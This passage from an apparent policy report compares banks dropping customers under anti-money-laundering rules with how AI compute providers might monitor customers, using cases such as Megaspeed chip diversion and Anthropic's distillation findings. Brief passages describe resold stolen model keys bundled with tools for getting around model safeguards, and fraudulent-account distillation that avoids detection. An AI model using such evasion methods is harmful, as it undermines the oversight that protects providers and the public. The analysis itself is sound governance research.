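A system like COSMIC would miss a training run split among compute providers if each part looked harmless to the provider running it. A system closer to TMNL could find it with far less data than the Dutch banks needed. Providers could leave out small customers and report only who rented the chips, how many, for how long and how much data the customer sent elsewhere. Even these records would show how quickly an AI company was expanding, which its competitors would like to know. Some of those competitors are compute providers, so a regulator or another independent body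 would have to hold the combined records.

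## Studies of customers refused service

When regulators make monitoring more expensive or raise the fines for missing a crime, some banks drop customers rather than monitor them more closely. Economists have measured how this practice, called de-risking, affected exporters in four countries. Compute providers have a much shorter record, but in November 2026 companies that sell AI chips reacted similarly to a new US export rule.

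### Why a bank drops an honest customer

A bank earns money from an account, pays for checks on it, and risks a fine if the customer turns out to be a criminal. It makes sense to keep the account if:

profit before checks > cost of checks + (chance of a fine × size of the fine)

In this invented example, the fine is $10 million:

| Customer | Yearly profit before checks | Cost of checks | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | What is left |
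|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | $1,000 | $100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $890 |
| Small money transfer firm | $3,000 | $2,500 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Large money transfer firm | $60,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 500 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The bank drops the small transfer firm and keeps the large one, although the large one is 20 times as likely to cost it a fine. The small firm's own conduct doesn't affect the decision, because the bank bases its estimate of the risk, 1 in 10,000, on its experience with such firms in general. It can't afford to find out more about this one because the usual checks already use up most of the profit.

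If the fine were $4 million, the expected fine would be $400, and the bank would keep the small firm as a customer at a profit of $100. A tougher regulator can therefore lead a bank to close a firm's account even when no one suspects the firm of a crime. The bank's performance figures may even improve, because former customers generate no more alerts.

### When foreign banks cut off local ones

The best evidence comes from correspondent banking. When a Croatian furniture maker sells to an American shop, its local bank usually has no account with the shop's bank. A large international bank, called the correspondent, holds an account for the local bank and passes the shop's payment on. It may also guarantee that the shop will pay once the furniture has shipped.

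In June 2014, US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for the fine, and the previous record was $1.9 billion. Other correspondent banks concluded that serving foreign banks had become riskier and stopped serving many of them.

In *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, De Haas and colleagues studied how exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey fared when local banks lost correspondent banks. They asked the local banks when this had happened and mapped the banks' branches. They then compared exporters in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had yet. The matched sample contained 23,751 firms in 706 towns.

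Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss, and 35.2 points less likely four years later. After two years, the value of their exports was 53.2 per cent lower than the comparison firms'. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports, and after four years they employed 11.8 per cent fewer people.

These effects are very large, given that a town counted as affected if it had just one affected branch. They are easier to believe because, on average, about 60 per cent of the branches in those towns had lost a correspondent bank. The two groups of exporters had also developed similarly beforehand, although one of the two statistical methods showed small differences. A later version of *Broken Relationships* by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues adds that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some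 firms closed.

The study is strong evidence of what losing a banking link does to a firm, but weaker evidence that AML rules caused the loss. Borchert and colleagues base the link to AML rules on timing and on a survey of 91 local banks in 28 economies. Of these banks, 37 per cent said the business was too small to justify the cost of extra customer checks, 32 per cent blamed stricter enforcement of AML and terrorist financing rules, and only 3 per cent named lower demand from their own customers. The most common answer fits the small transfer firm in the table, which had both low profit and expensive checks. But the surveyed banks were the ones that had lost services, and they had little reason to blame their own weak controls. Also, the BNP Paribas fine was for breaking sanctions, not for laundering.

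Worldwide counts show how widespread the withdrawal from correspondent banking was, but they are weaker evidence of its causes. In a World Bank survey reported in TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, nearly 75 per cent of the international banks had seen a decline in their correspondent relationships. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) counted about a fifth fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011, although the value of payments had grown. They also found that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Some withdrawals may therefore have reduced a real risk. Others probably had more to do with international banks' general retreat after the 2008 financial crisis.

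Trade also suffered at the national level. According to IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), export growth was 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, in emerging European countries where more correspondent banks had withdrawn. Borchert and colleagues consider such comparisons less reliable than their results for individual firms, since countries differ in many other ways. These studies measured the harm the withdrawals did, but not how much criminal money they stopped.

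### Where the payments went

Charities and remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings home, often work in countries that banks consider risky. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents US non-profit groups, published a survey of 305 American charities working abroad. About two-thirds reported banking problems. Delayed transfers were the most common, affecting 37 per cent, while only about 6 per cent had lost an account. Counting only closed accounts would therefore have missed most of the difficulties.

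About 42 per cent of the charities said they sometimes carried cash when they could not use a bank. If a bank refuses a charity's transfer to Somalia, the charity may therefore carry cash instead, without the record that a transfer would leave.

Money transfer firms described the same shift. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28 per cent of the firms that answered, and 45 per cent of their agents, no longer had access to a bank. Some of these firms had closed, but most kept operating through other channels, including cash couriers. GAO later interviewed money transfer firms that served fragile countries, and all four that served Somalia had moved money outside the banking system.

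These surveys show that refusing a customer does not necessarily stop the activity, and that investigators may lose track of it. They cannot measure how much money moved to other channels in total. They record what people said they did, and firms in trouble may have been more willing to answer.

The US Treasury's de-risking strategy of April 2023, which Congress had requested, also concluded that banks dropped customers mainly because of profitability. AML compliance costs were one of several factors that reduced profits. Banks also worried about their reputation and were unsure what examiners expected. The Treasury found that the worst affected customers were small and medium-sized money transfer firms, charities working abroad, and foreign banks with little business. It relied mostly on consultations with banks and their customers, so it could not determine what share of the closures AML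 rules had caused.

### The US dispute over "debanking"

American politicians call such refusals "debanking", especially when they suspect that a bank objected to a customer's politics, religion or line of business. In August 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on debanking. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*, the order directs bank regulators to identify institutions that have encouraged "politicized or unlawful" debanking, remedy past cases and prevent new ones.

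The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed the nine largest and published preliminary findings in December 2025. The OCC (2025) concluded that the banks had made "inappropriate distinctions" between lawful businesses from 2020 to 2023, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025). The affected industries included coal, Arctic oil and gas, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco and digital assets, according to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless' *OCC Calls Out America's Largest Banks for Politicized and Unlawful Debanking Behaviors*.

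The Native American Financial Services Association, a trade group for tribal lenders, notes in *OCC Flags Debanking Practices at Nine Large Banks* (2025) that the OCC identified no individual customers. The OCC's review is therefore evidence that the banks had restrictive policies, but not of how many customers lost an account. It also provides little evidence about AML rules. A bank that refuses to finance Arctic drilling probably does so because of its climate policy or its reputation. Laundering risk is a more plausible reason for refusing payday lenders and cryptocurrency firms, though not the only one.

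The OCC said it would continue the review and refer unlawful cases to the Attorney General where required. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule to stop their examiners from criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will damage a bank's public image.

Banks reply that regulators punish them both for keeping risky customers and for dropping them. TD Bank, for example, was on the OCC's list of nine banks criticised for refusing customers, fourteen months after its settlement of about $3 billion over money laundering. The two findings are compatible, since a bank can ignore suspicious cash and still turn away coal companies. But the banks have a point when the OCC criticises them for considering risks to their reputation, because its own examiners did the same until March 2025.

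Before the order, a bank risked a large fine for keeping the wrong customer but usually faced no penalty for wrongly dropping one. A penalty for unjustified refusals gives banks a reason to keep accounts they would otherwise drop. If the bank in the example expected to pay $600 for wrongly dropping the small transfer firm, it would keep the account and accept the $500 loss. It would also have to explain its decisions, which is difficult when it has filed a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR). A customer who gets no explanation may well suspect a political motive.

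### Who might lose access to computing power

Small customers would be the most likely to be refused service if compute providers had to do expensive checks. Suppose three safety researchers rent a server with eight H100 chips for 2,500 hours a year at $2 per chip-hour. They pay $40,000, and at a 10 per cent profit margin the provider earns $4,000. If their work raises ten alerts a year and each takes $500 of staff time to review, the provider loses $1,000, even if it is never fined. At the same margin, an AI developer that spends $100 million would earn the provider $10 million, enough to pay for a team of analysts.

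Safety researchers might also trigger more alerts than most customers. Some remove a model's safeguards to find out how easily others could do it, or test whether a model can break into a computer. In a provider's records, this work can look the same as the misuse it is meant to prevent.

Other groups would have different problems:

- **Start-ups** have little history for a provider to check, and their plans change often.
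- **Universities** may have hundreds of students and visiting researchers on one account, so the provider does not know who runs each job.
- **Foreign firms** may have owners whose identity is hard to establish from abroad, or come from a country that the provider treats as risky as a whole.
- **Small rental firms** have customers of their own, whom the company supplying their chips or computing capacity cannot see.

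The small firms that rent out compute are in much the same position as the local banks in Borchert and colleagues' study. They depend on a few large suppliers, and a supplier that distrusts some of a firm's customers can cut off all of them at once.

### Early signs after the November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. An H100 scores about 15,800 points under the usual US formula, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, so the limit would be roughly 760 H100s.

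Sellers of Nvidia chips told small compute rental firms, often called neoclouds, that they would not supply a firm that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia itself had earlier set a limit of half of a firm's GPUs. Faisal, citing The Information, says that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers before it allocates chips.

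The rule was meant to stop customers like a Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence. It also hurts customers it was not aimed at, such as a Chinese start-up that wants eight chips, far below the limit, or a rental firm that cannot expand because it has one small Chinese tenant. Customers with no connection to China may suffer as well. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in four Southeast Asian countries that they cannot ship servers already on order, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold.

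SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues also give a figure of at least about $11 billion for 2026, based on public trade statistics, so it reflects hardware rather than rental contracts. The two figures may overlap.

**The $12.58 billion does not measure collateral loss.** The rule was meant to stop large rentals to Chinese companies, and a delayed contract may still go ahead once the data centre has a licence. The count also covers only about two weeks, after an unusual rush. A week before the rule, Chinese AI firms were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity because they feared new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), so some of the cancelled business might not have existed otherwise.

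Investors were also concerned about neoclouds' debts, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* reports that renters other than large cloud companies and AI developers were already struggling to get computing power. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare similar rental firms with and without Chinese customers, much as Borchert and colleagues compared towns.

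Falling rental prices help any start-up or university that providers still accept. Stan reports that prices for renting the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, fell about 7 per cent in a month. Owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale, and Asian data centres are looking for American customers. No one has yet published a count of start-ups and universities that have lost access because of compliance costs.

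Some customers who are refused service may get compute where cloud providers can't monitor them. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million even before the rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training inside China, and estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts are already there. Nanos and colleagues infer much of this from gaps in trade statistics that also include ordinary servers, so the exact amount is uncertain.

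For monitoring, this resembles the charities' switch to cash. A foreign provider that rents chips to a Chinese developer has invoices and can measure power use. If the developer instead runs smuggled chips in China, the provider has no records of that work. The US government may still prefer this outcome if the developer ends up with much less computing power, but it should expect to learn less about what the developer is training.

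### Safeguards for refused customers

Banking regulators have tried several ways to protect customers, but there is little evidence on how well these protections work. A 2014 EU directive gives consumers who live legally in the EU the right to a basic payment account, unless opening it would break anti-money-laundering law. In France, a company that a bank has refused can also ask the central bank, the Banque de France, to choose a bank that must open an account for it.

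A basic allowance of computing power would be harder to make safe than a small bank account, which limits the damage a launderer can do, because a single server is enough to remove a model's safeguards. Publicly funded research computers might be a better fallback for universities and safety researchers, because staff could review a project once without monitoring it afterwards.

Notice periods are easier for compute providers to copy. British banks must normally give 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account opened since April 2026, with exceptions where they suspect serious crime. The US Treasury's strategy also favoured longer notice for charities and money transfer firms. A compute provider could stop a worrying job immediately but let the customer download its data and model while looking for another supplier. The customer might be able to copy its files within hours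 but could need months to find several hundred replacement chips.

An appeal is useful only if someone can examine the evidence. British bank customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms, but the secrecy of suspicious activity reports (SARs) limits what a bank can tell customers. Compute providers could let an independent reviewer see the billing records and telemetry behind a refusal. A safety research group could then show that it had permission to run what looked like a cyberattack, without publishing its methods.

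Safe harbours reduce the risk of a fine. A US law passed in 2021 protects banks that keep an account open at law enforcement's written request. A broader version for compute could protect any provider that completed specified checks, even if the customer later proved dangerous. In the banking example, removing the $1,000 expected fine would turn the bank's $500 loss on the small transfer firm into a $500 profit. A protected provider might do only the specified checks and ignore other warning signs, so the protection should not cover a provider that knew of strong evidence against a customer.

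A legal safe harbour would not have helped the neoclouds with small Chinese customers. That business was already below the legal limit, but their chip suppliers told them to give it up.

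## What providers have found in practice

In the two best-known disputes over how customers used rented computing power, journalists and government officials raised the alarm. The companies already held relevant records but looked for the evidence, or acted on it, only after others asked. Providers have done much better against thieves who break into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, because mining is easy to recognise and few honest customers do it.

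### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper worked with two Israeli outlets and cited three sources in the unit, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. The Guardian said the system dated from 2022, so Microsoft had apparently hosted the recordings for about three years.

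Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military in spring 2025 and said it found no evidence that the Defence Ministry had broken its terms of service. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. About seven weeks after the Guardian's article, Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

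The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees from the company's president, Brad Smith. They did not open the customer's files. They found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft probably also knew which part of the military it was serving. According to the press investigation described in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, internal company data linked several subscriptions to Unit 8200.

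Microsoft could use these records to check a specific accusation, but would have had little reason to suspect misuse from the records alone. A defence ministry that stores a lot of data and runs AI services on it might be keeping drone footage or ordinary back-ups. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers. Telemetry from AI accelerators would not have helped much either, because the main evidence concerned storage.

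Microsoft's public conclusion was also narrower than some headlines suggested. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article reprinted in the Irish Examiner, reports that the company told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms. Smith wrote only that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting and that the review was continuing.

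By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian later reported, in a report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, that the unit appeared to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions. Microsoft could have prevented the move only by freezing a government's account before checking whether the newspaper article was accurate.

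### Restricted chips in South-East Asia

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A company in Malaysia can buy such chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet, which US rules generally allowed until the November 2026 rule on large overseas rentals. Shipping the chips on to China without a licence is smuggling. Much of the confusion about Megaspeed, a chip rental firm based in Singapore, comes from mixing up remote use with smuggling.

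Company documents and trade records support much of the story. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports up to 2025 at $4.6 billion and describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

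Reuters reviewed 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 (*Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals*, The Straits Times, 2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company, appears in them repeatedly as a customer. It belongs to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but that figure includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure completed sales.

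The smuggling remains an allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In October 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about the "diversion of American advanced chips to China", relying on a press investigation. Singapore's police confirmed soon afterwards that they were investigating Megaspeed under domestic law, as Max Cherney reported for Reuters. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". That month, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms, including Apex, on its trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not say a diversion had occurred.

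Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. That is more direct evidence that chips reached China, but the link to Megaspeed's founder does not by itself prove that Megaspeed imported them.

#### Who could have noticed

The US government says it was the first to notice suspicious activity at Megaspeed. According to the joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, Commerce found the activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Megaspeed was blacklisted 17 months after the visit. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accuses Commerce of ignoring reports about the company, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

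No company in the supply chain had a complete set of records:

| Company | Records it would normally hold | What they could reveal | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its own sales, partners' sales reports, site visits | Unusually large orders; chips that nobody can locate | Sales that partners fail to report |
| Server maker | Orders, delivery addresses, payments | Which firm bought how many chips | Where the servers went later |
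| Data centre landlord | Leases and power meters | Whether enough machines are running | Who uses them over the internet |
| Rental firm | Customer contracts, billing, perhaps telemetry | The customer's name and the amount of computing | The customer's purpose, and anyone it resells to |

Ownership and money were the earliest warning signs. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, used company filings to trace a financial connection between Megaspeed and Alibaba, and found seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Thairath Online, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from. A supplier could have asked about Megaspeed's ownership and funding before shipping. The answer might have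 been innocent, since a customer's large deposits can pay for hardware, but it would probably have led to Alibaba.

Megaspeed's records also list 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, bought for $547 million, and a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 "computing modules". The matching numbers suggest that Megaspeed bought all the servers for Apex. At eight chips per server, they would contain about 18,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 operations in a little over six months at 34 per cent utilisation. Megaspeed would not have needed telemetry to know that Apex was capable of frontier training. In most cases, though, serving Apex remotely was lawful at the time.

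Power use is a simple check on whether chips are where their owner says they are. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load. Two of Megaspeed's recorded orders cover 3,450 such servers, which would need about 35 megawatts before cooling. If an importer's data-centre leases provide much less power than its chips would use, some of the chips must be idle or somewhere else. US officials noticed a mismatch of this kind between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The innocent explanation is that the chips were in a warehouse. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked further warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found.

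Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records nevertheless show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. These probably came from an order in Megaspeed's records for 249 GB300 modules at $804 million, dated July 2025. If each module was a standard rack of 72 chips, the order was for 17,928 chips, and both the order and the import work out at about $44,850 a chip. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese firm Inspur.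 **A chip maker's ban has little effect if its partners keep selling.**

Megaspeed's landlords also had an incomplete view, and at least one acted late. DayOne rented 18 megawatts to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne decided to end the relationship after the subsidiary appeared on the blacklist. According to Faisal (2026), in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*, DayOne began contacting its lenders the day after the listing and would end the relationship within 90 days. The first press reports about the investigations had appeared more than a year earlier. DayOne may have wanted a finding before dropping a lawful tenant, which is hard to call unreasonable given the debate about banks refusing customers.

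Although Reuters had the internal records, it could not establish which deals Megaspeed had fulfilled, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary export licences. These public accounts do not show what the Chinese customers trained.

### Stolen accounts and cryptocurrency mining

For years, cloud providers have been catching thieves who mine cryptocurrency on other companies' accounts. The thief finds a company's password or access key, starts as many machines as the account allows and keeps the coins they mine. The provider then bills the company for the machines.

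When someone mines cryptocurrency on a cloud account, the account's usage jumps, the processors run the same calculation at full speed day and night, and the machines usually contact known mining services. In a 2017 study, Rashid Tahir and colleagues used processor counters to recognise mining on ordinary processors and GPUs, and reported a detection rate of about 99.7 per cent. They tested known mining programs, so the result does not show how many real thieves a provider would miss.

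Google's security team examined 50 recently compromised cloud machines in 2021 and found that attackers had used 86 per cent of them to mine cryptocurrency. In 58 per cent of the cases where the team could reconstruct the timing, the attacker had downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. No analyst can review an alert that quickly, so the provider has to prevent such attacks or limit the damage automatically. In a campaign that Amazon described in December 2025, mining software was running within ten minutes of the break-in. Amazon's monitoring service detected similar behaviour across several customers' accounts, which no single victim could have seen.

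In 2023, Google was confident enough in its detection software to offer some paying customers up to $1 million towards the cost of cryptocurrency mining attacks that it missed. The offer was partly marketing, but it gives Google a financial reason to keep its detection rate high. The software can also scan a virtual machine's memory for traces of mining programs, which goes further than the billing records and telemetry discussed so far. Customers accept this scan because they are the likely victims of mining attacks. A customer hiding a training run would refuse it or rent bare-metal servers.

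Abuse is harder for providers to detect when the criminal opens the account. In January 2023, outside researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a group had created more than 130,000 accounts with various cloud services, some with stolen or fake payment cards, to mine cryptocurrency on free trials and on computing it never paid for. Each account used only a little computing, like a bank deposit below the reporting threshold.

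Thieves also steal access to AI models and resell it. The security company Sysdig reported in 2024 that one such attack could cost its victim more than $46,000 a day. In a lawsuit filed that December, Microsoft said it had discovered in July that a group was using keys stolen from Azure OpenAI customers. It said the group sold access along with tools for getting around the models' safeguards. A request made with a stolen key looks much like one from the key's owner.

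In both kinds of theft, the provider and the victim want the use stopped, and the victim can say for certain that it was unauthorised. Providers therefore learn quickly whether an alert was right, which banks rarely do. They also gain by acting, because victims often refuse to pay the bill. A developer that rents hardware under its own name for dangerous training pays on time, does not complain and may be a valued customer. Success against miners is therefore weak evidence of how well a provider would detect such a developer.

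### The copying of Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could see far more than a compute provider normally does. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

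| Developer | Exchanges | Signals that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts active in step, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Metadata is information about a request, such as when and from where someone sent it. A compute provider holds similar account and payment data on its customers, so it could look for some of the same links between accounts. Anthropic also found that the requests differed from ordinary use in their volume, their structure and their narrow focus on the abilities most valuable for training another model.

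Content alone was not enough, and Anthropic saw the pattern only when it compared many accounts. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and Anthropic notes that a single request could look harmless. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Some of the traffic went through other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic needed information from outside its own service. Anthropic says that industry partners who had seen the same actors confirmed some of its conclusions.

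Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Of these cases, this one comes closest to early detection of a training project. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic does not say when the campaigns began or how long it took to notice them.

The provider of MiniMax's chips would have had much less to notice. Suppose each of the 13 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, and a developer used them once to fine-tune a model that uses 10 billion weights for each token. The job would take:

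6 × (10 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations

One server with eight H100s could finish that in less than four days at 34 per cent utilisation. Reinforcement learning with the copied material could take far more computing, but nothing in the provider's records would link the job to Claude.

Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence, but it has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also competes with all three companies and uses the case to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The description of coordinated accounts is fairly convincing because the different kinds of evidence support each other. Anthropic also claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant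 part" on American models, but supporting this would require evidence about how they trained their models, which Anthropic did not have.

### Cases that never become public

There appears to be no public case from 2026, up to early December, in which a compute provider used its own billing records or telemetry to discover dangerous AI training or deployment. Anthropic's case is the closest, but Anthropic discovered the copying as the operator of a model rather than as a provider of compute. Providers may have found nothing, or they may have closed accounts without publicly reporting what they found.

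An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose thieves use 100 stolen accounts for mining, while other customers run 100 small fine-tuning jobs that remove a model's safeguards. The provider detects 90 of the mining cases and one of the fine-tuning jobs, and publishes a third of what it finds. The public then hears of 30 mining cases and most likely no fine-tuning jobs, although the two were equally common. Google's figure of 86 per cent may overstate mining for the same reason, because a thief who quietly used a machine for something else was less likely to end up in the sample.

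The publicly known cases are also skewed by people's motives for disclosing them. In disclosing its case, Anthropic was the injured party and had a policy argument to make. Unit 8200's use of Azure became public because insiders talked to journalists. A provider that discovers it has served a dangerous customer for a year has good reasons to keep quiet, including its reputation, its duty of confidentiality and possible legal liability.

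C4ADS believes its findings on smuggled chips "almost certainly understate the true volume". It found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought. It counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly, so it would have missed a smuggled server labelled as ordinary computer equipment, and its university records covered only six months.

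The bias can also make providers look worse than they are. If a provider asks a suspicious customer for documents and turns it away before it rents anything, there is no incident for a journalist to investigate. Public cases can therefore show which records reveal an activity, but they are not enough to calculate a detection rate. Providers could take a first step towards one by publishing how many accounts they investigated each year, what first drew their attention, how long each case had been running and how many customers turned out to be innocent.

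## Reporting duties in banking law and in rules for compute providers

No US law in force in early December 2026 appears to require a compute provider to report a customer because the customer's AI work looks dangerous. Banks have had a general duty to report suspicious customers, in roughly its present form, since 1996. Compute providers may instead need a licence under a rule in force since November 2026, depending on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters and how many chips they let the customer use.

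### What the law asks of banks

The federal rule covers transactions that add up to at least $5,000. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does
- the customer has arranged the transactions to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, for example by structuring
- the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for this customer, and the bank has looked for a reasonable explanation and found none.

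The rule about unusual behaviour covers Marlow Tile's cash deposits. A compute provider could apply the same test to a customer that cannot explain why its use of compute contradicts its attestation. Whether a bank has "reason to suspect" also depends on what a competent bank would have concluded from the facts, so a bank cannot excuse a failure to report by saying it never looked at its own records.

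The law also protects the bank's employees from customers' lawsuits, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether this protection requires the bank to have acted in good faith. An employee who deliberately tells a customer about a report risks up to five years in prison.

A bank pays only a small fine for carelessly failing to report one transaction. Fines for wilful failures are much higher, and if a bank lacks a proper monitoring programme, each day at each branch can count as a separate violation, which helps explain how penalties can reach the size of TD Bank's. A law passed in 2021 also requires FinCEN to give banks periodic summaries of which reports proved useful, but only "to the extent practicable".

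The reforms of 2025 and 2026 mostly reduce paperwork. The official guidance of October 2025, which relaxed the reporting of ordinary cash deposits, also told banks they need not review a customer again after each report to see whether the suspicious behaviour has continued. The Senate bill to raise the cash threshold to $30,000 would also double banks' usual SAR threshold to $10,000. But as long as banks face heavy penalties for missing a case and none for an unnecessary report, they still have the motive to over-report that Takáts described.

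British law is stricter in some ways. Banks must report suspected laundering of any amount, and an employee who fails to do so can go to prison for up to five years. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making it. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait up to another 31 days, which a court can extend.

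A compute provider could similarly hold a suspicious job while the authorities looked at it, but the delay would be expensive. Seven working days are at least nine calendar days. For a customer renting 38,000 H100s at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, nine idle days would cost between $12 million and $25 million. The power would make sense only in a few very large cases, and legislators would have to decide who pays if the customer is innocent.

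### The first American rules for compute

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports based on the amount of computing power involved rather than on suspicion. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Compute providers can seldom recognise such data, so the lower threshold depended on developers being honest about what data they used.

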